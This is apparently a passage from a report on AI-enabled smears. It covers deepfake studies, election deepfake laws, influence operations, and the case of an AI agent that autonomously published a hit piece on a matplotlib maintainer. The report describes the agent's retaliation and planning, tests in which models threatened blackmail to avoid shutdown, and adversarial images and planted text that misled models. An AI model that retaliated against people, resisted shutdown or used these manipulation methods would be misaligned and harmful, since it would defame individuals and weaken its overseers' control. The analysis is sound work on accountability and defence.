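Social context could also help an attacker. People who already think the worst of a woman in politics need little evidence to believe a sexual slur against her, as Hunter's messages showed.

### Experiments on whether fakes lower opinion

Researchers can rarely measure the effect of a single fake in a real election, so they have turned to randomized experiments. The most direct test is a Dutch study, *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, 2021), which used a deepfake of a Christian Democratic politician appearing to joke about the crucifixion. In an online experiment with 278 people, those who saw it thought less of him than a control group did, but no less of his party. The religious voters most likely to be offended also thought less of the party.

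*Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) draws on this experiment to warn that an attacker could do more damage by tailoring deepfakes to particular groups. The experiment supports the warning only weakly, because the group that reacted this way was smaller than Dobber and colleagues had expected, and any subgroup in a sample of 278 is small.

Larger studies have focused more on whether people believe deepfakes than on whether deepfakes make them like a politician less. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. About a sixth were deceived and about a third were unsure, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, presented fabricated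 scandals to 5,750 Americans. Nearly half believed the deepfake videos, about the same share as believed the scandals when they were presented as text headlines or audio clips.

These results suggest that a fake can damage a politician, but that video is not especially effective at doing so. However, the studies used fakes made with older technology, and Farid called the March 2026 Talarico fake "hyper-realistic". The experiments also differ from real smears in ways that could raise or lower the effect. Participants see a clip once, from a stranger, and soon learn that it was false. By contrast, Hunter's uncle heard about her video from a friend, in a town where many other people had seen it.

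*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), an observational study, found that most deepfakes came from accounts with small followings and reached few people. Highly realistic ones were rare but drew more engagement than most other political categories. These findings suggest that the average fake is less of a concern than a convincing one released at the right moment.

Campaigns may use labelled deepfakes because a fake can do harm even when viewers recognise it as fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, made this point about politicians to Walker. The explanation remains a hypothesis for these advertisements, since none of the three experiments measured viewers' feelings after a clearly labelled attack.

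### The liar's dividend

Nate Persily, who co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative, told Walker that he worries less about people believing fakes than about people dismissing real recordings as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars gain from this tactic. Each well-publicised forgery makes both honest and dishonest denials more believable, and voters who can't check the evidence can't tell which denials are honest.

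*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing true stories as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read a response invented for the study. Some responses stressed uncertainty, for example by saying that nobody can know what is true with so much false information around. Others tried to rally supporters by blaming the politician's opponents for the story.

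Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician among opponents as well as allies, and they worked better than staying silent or apologising. But they worked only when participants had read about the scandal, and gained the politician little or nothing when participants had seen a video of it.

That is the most important limit on the finding, and it may not last. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when few Americans had seen a convincing fake video of a politician. By late 2026 Texans had seen several such videos of one candidate. Barari and colleagues found an early sign of the problem when they asked people to tell real clips from deepfakes. Party loyalty made little difference to how well people recognised the deepfakes but a large difference to how well they recognised the real clips, which suggests that partisans were calling genuine footage fake when it embarrassed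 their own side.

The experiments also provide little evidence about politicians who tell the truth. Motley Broom would give the same explanation if the photographs were genuine, so a witness's statement helps her more than her own does. Hunter, however, could not have produced a witness to show that she was never in a film.

### Election laws and free speech

Roughly half of the American states have laws on campaign deepfakes, many of which only require disclosure, and Congress has passed almost nothing. The First Amendment, which protects most false statements, is an obstacle for the strictest state laws. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a plurality of the justices reasoned that the normal remedy for false speech is true speech. Defamation is an exception, but a politician who sues for it must prove that the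 speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth.

Satire has strong protection because it often works by attributing absurd statements to real people. A magazine's mock advertisement had the preacher Jerry Falwell describing drunken sex with his mother. No reasonable reader could have taken it as fact, and in 1988 the Supreme Court threw out the award he had won over it.

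When a law restricts political speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and that nothing less restrictive would achieve it.

| Law | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (2019) | Makes it a crime to create and publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election, with intent to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result; up to a year in jail | In force |
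| Minnesota (2023) | Makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake near an election, without the person's consent, in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result | In force while a lawsuit continues |
| California, on speakers (2024) | Banned deceptive AI content about candidates in the 120 days before an election; satire was exempt only with a prominent label | A federal judge struck it down in August 2025 under the First Amendment |
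| California, on platforms (2024) | Required large platforms to remove or label such content | The same judge struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post |

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative videos, cloned Kamala Harris's voice for a parody campaign advertisement, which Elon Musk shared on X. California's governor then signed laws against deceptive election deepfakes. Kohls sued immediately, and X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined the challenge. Kohls objected that the label required for satire would have filled his whole screen. Judge John Mendez called the ban on people posting such deepfakes "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and first blocked it in October 2024.

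Supporters of such laws argue that true speech can't counter a fake in time. An election happens once, a fake can appear the night before, and a defamation suit takes years. They also argue that a forged recording differs from a false claim because it fakes the evidence people use to judge claims. Opponents answer that these laws let officials decide which attacks on officials are illegal, and that people who fear prosecution will hold back legitimate jokes and criticism. They add that voters can hear a candidate's denial within hours.

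The Irish case gives the opponents some support, since Connolly's denial reached the news quickly and she won easily. Hunter's case supports the other side, because her party judged that a denial would spread the video. But the video was a sexual fake, which laws on intimate images can address without regulating political speech.

Texas wrote its ban so narrowly that it covers few attacks. Its 30-day window excluded the NRSC's advertisement, which appeared nearly eight months before the November vote, and Paxton's, which appeared about two months before. Even within the window, an advertiser that used a faint label could argue that it did not intend to deceive. Disclosure laws lead to the same dispute. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI advertisement against the governor, Kathy Hochul, because it lacked a required label. The Republican campaign behind the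 advertisement replied that it was satire.

Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked a court to suspend Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes while their suit proceeded. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 9 February 2026. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that Franson's 16-month wait after the law passed undercut the urgency such a request needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The trial judge had also found that Kohls couldn't seek the order, because his videos carry parody labels and the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe.

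The ruling therefore leaves open whether the law is constitutional. Minnesota can argue that its ban is narrower than California's because it covers only realistic fakes, not obvious parody. The challengers can cite a 2014 Eighth Circuit decision that struck down Minnesota's ban on false statements about ballot questions, partly because opponents could answer falsehoods with speech of their own. X sued separately to challenge the deepfake law in April 2025.

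## An AI agent's article attacking a software volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an article of about 1,100 words that accused Scott Shambaugh, a software volunteer, of prejudice and insecurity. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it post, send email or submit code with little supervision. Dazhon Darien and James Strahler used AI to make their material and then chose who would see it, whereas this agent both wrote and published the article. Its operator, the anonymous person who set it up and ran it, denies having asked for the attack.

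### A rejected code change

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review changes that other people propose. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) explains that coding agents had brought a surge of poor proposals to projects like his. Matplotlib therefore requires every change to have a human behind it who can show that they understand the code.

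One proposal came from the GitHub account of an agent named MJ Rathbun. It sped up a calculation in three places, cutting the time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%, by the agent's figures. Shambaugh closed it and wrote that the task was for human contributors. He had found the possible improvement himself and spent longer describing and timing it than the change would have taken, because he wanted to leave an easy first task for new programmers. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would have rejected the code from anyone.

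The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work on GitHub. It found at least seven of his speed improvements that the project had accepted, one with a gain of 25%, and built its article around comparing them with the 36% gain from its own proposal. According to Shambaugh, it also searched the wider internet for personal information and stated invented details as facts. The article, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", claimed that the proposal had made him doubt his own value and that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent posted a link to the article under the closed proposal, with a comment that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in a blog post: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

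In a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent described all this under the heading "Counterattack". It listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons, and planned to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and to consider appealing to the other maintainers. The agent later published an apology but left the article online.

Much of the article rested on facts that anyone could check. Shambaugh had closed the proposal because of who made it, and he had made similar improvements himself. The damaging claim was that he acted out of fear and prejudice, which is hard to disprove because it concerns his private motives. The accurate details about his work made the accusations more believable, just as the real photographs probably made the forged ones more believable in Strahler's case.

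The article names one person and is aimed at lowering other people's opinion of him, so it fits most of the definition of a reputational attack. It is less clear that the attack was "deliberate", as the definition requires. That depends on what the operator did, because a language model can write about fighting back without anyone having decided to hurt Shambaugh.

### How the operator set up the agent

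The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that, according to the security journalist Krebs (2026), came out in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, connects a language model to the web, email, calendars and chat apps, and acts without waiting for a prompt.

Six days after the article appeared, the operator contacted Shambaugh, who published the operator's account. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. They ran it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from their personal files, and gave it its own accounts. They also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

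Scheduled reminders prompted the agent to look for projects, propose changes and answer comments. The operator preferred reading about its work to getting messages from it, so they told it to keep a public blog. The agent therefore already had a place to publish an attack.

The operator's messages to the agent were mostly a few words long, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they neither ordered the article nor read it before publication. After the agent reported complaints about the article, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional".

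OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a plain-English file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session and may rewrite. The published version for MJ Rathbun opens by telling the agent that it is important and adds, "Your a scientific programming God!" It also instructs the agent to have strong opinions, push back against bullying by humans or AI, and support free speech. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibits being an "asshole" and leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game."

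Shambaugh found the file remarkable for being so ordinary. People who want a model to misbehave often use elaborate prompts to get past its safety training, and this file contains nothing of the kind. Theahura, a blogger he quotes, called it "a very tame configuration". But the file was also the only known check on what the agent published. A rule against unpleasantness depends on how the model interprets it, and a model also instructed never to stand down could easily treat a public attack as justified.

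### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh gave three possible explanations for how the article came about and estimated the odds of each. The estimates are his judgement, and he was the article's target, but he lists evidence both for and against the explanation he favours.

He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without its operator asking for or approving it. Activity data show the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the article appeared eight hours in. The agent researched him and wrote posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could by hand. The posts read like AI writing, whereas the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and rambles more. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which is odd for a troll. Nor did anyone have much reason to expect that a quarrel over a few lines of code would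 attract attention.

Most of this evidence shows only that a model wrote the text, not whether a person told it to. An agent that works round the clock can still receive instructions, and a model writes just as fast when someone has asked it to. The apology and the lack of further attacks are better evidence because they bear on what the operator wanted.

Within the 75%, Shambaugh distinguishes two scenarios. In the first, the operator wrote a combative personality file and didn't monitor the results. Mistakes in the file such as "Your a" and "1st ammendment" point to a human author. In the second, the agent's own edits made the file more combative over time. Some lines look AI-written, and the operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. They also say the agent spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and absorbed what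 it found there. But the operator has an obvious interest in blaming the agent's edits, and the file requires the agent to tell its user about any change. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of both scenarios.

Shambaugh estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward, and could have invented both the statement and the personality file. They could message the agent throughout the 59 hours. Their motive could have been attention, curiosity or ideology. Money is a less likely motive. Someone created a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN an hour or two after the story took off on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, but Shambaugh thinks outsiders were probably cashing in.

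The remaining 5% covers the possibility that a human posed as an agent and either wrote the article or prompted a chatbot for it by hand. As far as Shambaugh knew, nothing like the attack had happened before, and researchers at Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. He doesn't apply that figure to his own case, partly because it may include people who merely told their agents what to post.

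### The case for doubting autonomy

The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026) appeared four days after the article, before the operator came forward. The essay argues that signs of machine autonomy tend to disappear once researchers disclose the exact instructions and set-up, and it criticises the *Wall Street Journal* for reporting the attack without those details. Its questions include who created the agent's accounts and whether anyone told it when to blog or instructed it to react angrily.

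The essay also suggests that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may have been running a publicity campaign and that Shambaugh may have been part of an experiment. Nothing that has come out since supports either idea. But the operator's statement does support part of the essay's general argument. A human set up the accounts, told the agent to blog and approved of it answering people unsupervised, so the attack was less spontaneous than "autonomous agent" suggests.

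Others also questioned whether the agent had acted on its own. Daniel Feenberg, in a reader comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), wrote that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. According to Notebookcheck, most Reddit users suspected a human or deliberate trolling. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that a person could just as easily prompt one to do it. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally and used the character to hit back.

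The operator had two records that could settle most of the argument: the full exchange of messages with the agent and dated versions of the personality file. Shambaugh asked for the file's history but received a statement and one version of the file. The companies whose models the operator used may hold parts of the exchange, but the operator spread the work among them, which made the exchange harder for outsiders to reconstruct.

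The operator's statement also contains the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". It stands between two denials, so the operator probably left out the word "not", but nobody can check. The operator admits to writing "respond how you want", and an instruction to go after Shambaugh could have been about as short. Shambaugh's ranking of the explanations is reasonable, but the public evidence can't rule out such a message.

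### Comments, invented quotations and six days online

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its article instead of to his reply or the full discussion. This was his impression of comments about himself, and people who comment aren't typical readers. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported it as a share of "online commenters" in general. Still, the estimate suggests that a fluent, one-sided account can persuade readers who don't look further.

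Shambaugh was unusually well placed to respond. He knew the author was software, so he didn't have to fear an obsessive stranger. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and he had time to write a long reply the same day. His reply brought the article a much larger audience than a blog post about a charting library would normally have. Fear of attracting attention in this way kept Cara Hunter's party in Northern Ireland silent. Replying seems to have worked for Shambaugh, because most people saw the accusation together with his answer.

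On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about the incident with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content could enter "a persistent public record". Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published two days later, admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this a serious failure of the site's standards.

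TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) reports how Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the site until it dismissed him, explained the quotes. He was ill with a fever and used an experimental tool built on Claude to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words, and didn't check it against the original.

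The invented quotations were an accident and did not insult Shambaugh, so they were not a reputational attack, but they still did him some harm. The site withdrew the whole story, and he reported that some readers took the retraction to mean that the agent's attack had never happened.

The agent meanwhile kept proposing code changes to other projects and blogging about them. The operator never explained why they let it run for six days after the article appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped posting on GitHub. He had found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them, to avoid a witch hunt.

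### Who is responsible when no one ordered the attack

In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent itself claimed that a boss who corrects an employee after the event bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, and that an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The first claim is backwards, since failing to set limits in advance is usually a reason for more blame. The second is false, because an operator can switch an agent off, take away its ability to publish, or insist on reading everything before it is published. Shambaugh advised readers not to make much of the comment, because in it the agent also claimed to have deployed itself.

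Feenberg compared the agent to a typewriter, which can't be responsible for anything, so that all the blame falls on the human. The conclusion holds, but the comparison explains it less well, because a typist chooses every word and this operator may have chosen none. The operator is more like someone who leaves a dangerous machine running unattended. Such a person can be morally responsible for an attack without having wanted it, but whether this carelessness would meet the legal standard for defamation is a separate question.

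The case against the operator is strongest for the period after publication. By their own account, the operator knew that the agent had linked to a blog post and that people were objecting. They could have read the post in a few minutes and deleted it, but they told the agent to be more professional and left the article up. This failure would be the same under any explanation in which there really was an agent.

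Holding an operator responsible does little for the target if nobody can identify the operator. Shambaugh contrasts the agent's operator with Ars Technica, where readers knew whom to hold to account, the reporter apologised under his own name and the editor corrected the record. He wants rules that would identify AI agents as such, make operators liable for what their agents do, allow others to trace an agent to its owner, and oblige platforms to enforce all this. Platforms are probably the practical place to start, because an agent needs someone's site to reach readers. No company can shut down every agent, since OpenClaw runs on personal computers, often with models that anyone can download.

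The Internet Governance Project would rather rename AI safety research "software liability" research and study how to divide the costs of a harmful product among the companies and people involved. Applied to Shambaugh's case, that approach would also raise questions about OpenClaw's developers. Some readers of his blog who build agent software argued that a personality file is no safeguard, and one described a system that would have held the article as a draft until the operator approved it. That would help with careless operators if they left it switched on, but an operator who writes "you respond, dont ask me" might turn it off.

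AI companies could make their models refuse to write such articles. Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude do refuse if someone asks through their websites, but he described no test. A reader objected that nobody would need to ask for an attack, since a request for an emotional argument against discrimination would produce much the same text. It is also not known which model wrote the article. Shambaugh also points to Anthropic's 2025 tests, in which models threatened to expose extramarital affairs to avoid being shut down. Anthropic called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, so they are weak evidence about everyday use, but they do show that a model's good conduct in a chat window may not carry over to an agent pursuing a goal.

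Will Knight, who writes a newsletter about AI research, reports that agents running in a university lab searched the web, worked out that a researcher named Bau was in charge, and sent him emails complaining that nobody was paying attention to them. One talked about taking its concerns to the press. None published an attack, but MJ Rathbun also looked up the person in charge and considered publicity.

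The columnist Elizabeth Spiers, in *Revenge of the Angry Bot*, blames the industry's haste to release such agents on the "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept unsafe practices because nothing bad has happened yet. Shambaugh thinks one person running a hundred agents could harm thousands of people. Writing that many articles would cost little, though most would probably go unread. It is unclear how often agents have attacked people since. On 14 November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon that he expected both directed and unintentional harassment by agents to become more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting examples.

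### When an AI assistant reads the accusation

An article that no one reads could still do harm if software finds it. Shambaugh expected that a person who found the attack would probably ask him about it or look up the original discussion. He was more worried about an employer who asks ChatGPT to review his job application and gets back a report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. That employer might never see the article or learn that software wrote it.

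When Shambaugh asked various chatbots to research his case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two of his readers had a simpler explanation for Claude's refusals. They said people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with text that makes Claude stop responding. If they are right, strangers changed what an assistant would report about a dispute by posting on a page it was likely to read. Such refusals don't help the target of an attack either. The one that sent Edwards to ChatGPT also blocked access to Shambaugh's own account of what had happened.

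Images are a more direct way to mislead an assistant about a person. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images so slightly that people could barely see the difference, but AI models mistook them for something else. The team, at ETH Zurich in Switzerland, developed the alterations using freely available image models, and the altered images also fooled commercial ones. Unlike a deepfake, which deceives the person looking at it, these images deceive the model. The method doesn't require persuading a model to lie, because the model reports what it has misidentified, and a user would have trusted the answer.

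For the main test of mistaken identity, Zhang and colleagues used photographs of ten public figures, including Donald Trump, Beyoncé, Jackie Chan and Taylor Swift. They altered each photograph nine times, once towards each of the other nine people, which gave 90 images. They asked four models who was in each picture.

| Model | Failed to name the person really shown | Gave the name the researchers had chosen |
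|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

Hiding a person's identity from a model was much easier than getting the model to misidentify them as a particular other person. A smear requires the second, which succeeded less often but still at high rates. Grok gave the chosen name for the equivalent of 49 out of 90 images. Success also depended on whether the two people shared characteristics such as gender and race. A real attacker could do better than these averages by trying several versions in private and publishing one that worked.

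Zhang and colleagues left GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of this test because both refuse to identify people in images. Companies usually defend this rule on privacy grounds, but it also protects people's reputations by preventing the models from naming the wrong person.

A model that refuses to recognise faces may still attach the wrong name to a news story. In a separate demonstration, the team altered a screenshot of a news article about a drug-dealing arrest so that models would associate it with Elon Musk, who had nothing to do with the case. When asked who the article was about, Grok and Qwen answered Musk in all five attempts, while GPT and Claude declined to identify anyone. With a second article, whose headline named the man it was really about, the team reports that every model except Llama named Musk every time. The wording implies that this includes GPT and Claude.

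Checking the picture online doesn't reliably correct the mistake. When the team altered a photograph of Trump to resemble Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk, so an assistant that searched the web with the same picture would find results that seemed to confirm its error.

The method is limited for most targets because a model can name the person in an altered photograph only if it already associates that name with a face. That is likely for Musk and unlikely for a matplotlib maintainer. An attacker who wants assistants to describe someone like Shambaugh negatively would do better with text that links an accusation to a searchable name, as the agent's article did. Zhang and colleagues' attacks all use images, so their success rates don't indicate how often an assistant would repeat such an article.

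## How attacks on one person differ from mass influence operations

MJ Rathbun's article could have lost Scott Shambaugh a job if a single employer had believed it. An influence operation has to persuade many more people. Platforms and AI companies designed many of their defences to counter such operations, and those defences often miss an attack that reaches only a few people who know the target.

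| | Attack on one person | Mass influence operation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the intended audience | One person to a few hundred, such as a boss, a board or a family | Thousands to millions of strangers |
| Belief sought | A specific claim, such as "he said this" | A general attitude, such as distrust of a government |
| How many must believe it | Most of a small group, sometimes only one person | A small share of the audience, but many people in total |
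| How long the effect must last | Until the audience acts, which may take hours | Months or years, or until an election |
| Evidence left for investigators | One email or account, and traces on the attacker's devices | Many accounts and posts that resemble each other |
| Who can answer | The target, whom the audience may already distrust | Governments, journalists, platforms and rival parties |

Smears of election candidates fall between the two columns, because they concern one person but need a large audience.

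OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that promoted a supposed research institute and its "sovereignty" index, which presented Russia favourably. The campaign could succeed without readers believing any particular score, as long as enough of them came away with a slightly better opinion of Russia. The Pikesville recording, by contrast, depended on listeners believing that one man had said certain words. A specific claim is easier to disprove, but it also gives people a reason to act at once.

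Once the audience has acted, the attacker no longer needs anyone to believe the claim. An employer who learns the truth a month after a dismissal has to admit a mistake, perhaps pay compensation and decide what to do about the replacement. The people who made the decision also have a reason to defend it.

Governments and news outlets can rebut an influence operation without having been accused of anything. An accused person's denial carries less weight, as Eric Eiswert found in Baltimore County. The person's employer could correct the record with more authority, but is often the audience the attacker has just deceived.

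### A million viewers and a board of twelve

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fake video about a political issue reaches one million voters and changes the minds of 1 in 1,000 of them, or 1,000 people. If all 1,000 switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates moves by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points if every viewer votes. A shift of that size would have decided Cara Hunter's election, which she won by 14 votes, but not Catherine Connolly's, which she won by 34 points.

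Suppose someone emails a forged recording of a charity's director to its 12-member board, which can dismiss her with seven votes. The attacker needs to persuade only seven people, but they make up 58% of the audience, a share more than 580 times the video's success rate.

If each of the 12 members has the same chance *p* of being persuaded and decides independently, the chance that at least seven are persuaded is the sum of C(12, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *k*) for *k* from 7 to 12, where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 12 members.

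| Chance of persuading each member | Average number persuaded | Chance of persuading seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the video's rate) | 0.01 | Practically zero |
| 30% | 3.6 | 4% |
| 50% | 6 | 39% |
| 70% | 8.4 | 88% |

The quality of the fake therefore matters much more to this attacker. A crude forgery that fools a few people in every thousand can be useful in a mass campaign but would be useless in an attack on one person. Cheap voice cloning can move an amateur from the top of the table towards the bottom.

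Real board members don't vote independently. If every member follows the chair, a fake with a 30% chance of persuading the chair has the same chance of getting the director dismissed. Existing hostility also helps the attacker. If three members already want her gone, the attacker needs only four of the other nine, and at 30% each the chance of success rises from 4% to 27%.

Defences also work differently against the two attacks. If a platform removes the video after 100,000 views, the number of people who change their minds falls from 1,000 to 100. Removing the email after all 12 members have opened it achieves nothing, but the director can contact them all in an afternoon. If an expert's report lowers each member's chance of being persuaded from 70% to 30%, the director's risk of dismissal falls from 88% to 4%.

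A small audience helps a target who knows who received the fake, hears about it before the recipients act on it and can get independent evidence quickly. Many targets can't do all three. James Strahler's first victim in Ohio could not know everyone he had written to. Eric Eiswert's union had expert findings within 48 hours, but by then the school system had removed him.

### What defenders look for

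Investigators often find influence operations through repetition. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included hostile comments, accusations of far-right sympathies and complaints to politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to edit a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

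The status report mentioned a hashtag that called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found accounts on several platforms posting the same memes, including one that showed her edited into a photograph with the leader of a nationalist group. Many of the accounts were created in late October. The operators estimated that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

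When an attacker sends only one email, investigators have no second account to compare with the first and no shared hashtag to search for. Police tied the Pikesville recording to Dazhon Darien through a Gmail account and arrested him about three months after the clip spread.

Defenders also decide what deserves attention by measuring reach. OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 to 6, mainly by how far their material travels. Category 1 material stays on one platform, while Category 4 material has reached mainstream media. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a fake research centre. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted.

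Reach is a sensible measure when the attacker wants to change public opinion. None of the YouTube videos against Takaichi that OpenAI found had more than four views, and OpenAI concluded that the campaign had achieved little. An attack meant to get one person dismissed could succeed with four views if the viewers sat on the committee making the decision.

A different Russian operation shows how much reach depends on who posts. It produced seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts posted six of them. The most viewed, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. Someone attacking a colleague doesn't need followers because they can send the material directly to the people who decide the colleague's future.

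A platform can label a post as AI-made, but the label doesn't follow a recording that someone downloads and sends by email or WhatsApp. Public fact-checkers have limited time and tend to choose claims that many people have seen, so they rarely examine an accusation against a school secretary. Publishing a fact-check would also tell thousands of strangers about the accusation.

These defences can still help once a private attack becomes public. Platforms could have limited the spread of the Pikesville clip after it left the teachers' inboxes, but by then the school system had heard it.

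### Forty-three experts on who gets protected

In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) asked 43 specialists in trust and safety, the work of protecting people from harmful content and conduct online, how AI was changing their field. The experts came from 15 countries and attended five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. They wrote down their experiences with AI and the changes they expected, then discussed how attackers might use it.

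One expert in the harassment workshop said that targets now include high school teachers and students as well as celebrities. Another recalled that a forger used to need Photoshop, expertise and time. A participant also said that "lone wolfs" could now do what once took a large operation.

A child-safety expert expected protection to depend on status, and suggested that a platform might act quickly for Taylor Swift but that the same speed for somebody else was "unlikely". Harassment experts also felt that platforms often prioritize issues where they have clear legal duties over abuse that is harder to define.

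The election experts were less alarmed about AI itself. They thought it might have only a modest effect, because the internet already held more false political content than anyone could moderate. Their view fits the difference between influence operations and attacks on one person. Another fake adds little to the propaganda already online, but AI lets a jealous colleague target someone with a convincing fake that he couldn't have made before.

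Kelley and colleagues warn that platforms' trust-and-safety teams often use the same staffing, policies and tools for every kind of harm, and that an improvement in one field may not carry over to another. A more flexible policy helped in one participant's case, in which a man reported an AI-made image of himself that someone was using to extort him. The image was legal in the country that hosted it, but the platform removed it for breaking its own rules.

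The study records expert opinion and doesn't measure how often platforms fail ordinary people. Only one group of eight to ten participants discussed each subject. Four of the five researchers work at Google, which also hosted the workshops, and participants knew of its involvement. That could have softened criticism of platforms, although the transcripts contain plenty of it.

### Judging a person by a video known to be fake

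A false video can leave its target worse off even after a label or denial convinces the audience that it is false. Psychologists have studied the continued influence of corrected information since the 1990s. In a standard experiment, people read that flammable materials in a closet may have fed a warehouse fire, and later learn that the closet was empty. Many still mention the materials when asked what made the fire so bad.

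Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, tested whether a warning would protect a person shown confessing in a deepfake. In three preregistered experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake in which someone seemed to admit to a crime or a moral failing, then answered questions about that person's guilt.

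In the first two experiments, the person was John Carter, a fictional local politician. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, describes a one-minute clip that starts and stops abruptly. Carter sits in a bar with a glass of wine, speaking quietly to someone off camera over background noise. Like Dazhon Darien's recording, the clip seems to capture a conversation in secret.

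The video influenced judgements of guilt even among participants who believed a warning about it and knew that it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that telling viewers that a video is a deepfake does not entirely remove its influence. They point out that current efforts to regulate AI rely heavily on such transparency.

The samples are better suited to showing that the effect exists than to measuring its size. If researchers split 175 people into two equal groups, they have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which is a moderate effect. They could easily miss a smaller one, and their estimates would be imprecise.

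The effect could be weaker in a real workplace. Participants knew nothing about Carter except what they learned from the video and the study, and some may have answered questions about his guilt as if he were a character in a story. A board has usually known its director for years. It can take time and seek advice before deciding, and it can be sued for getting the decision wrong.

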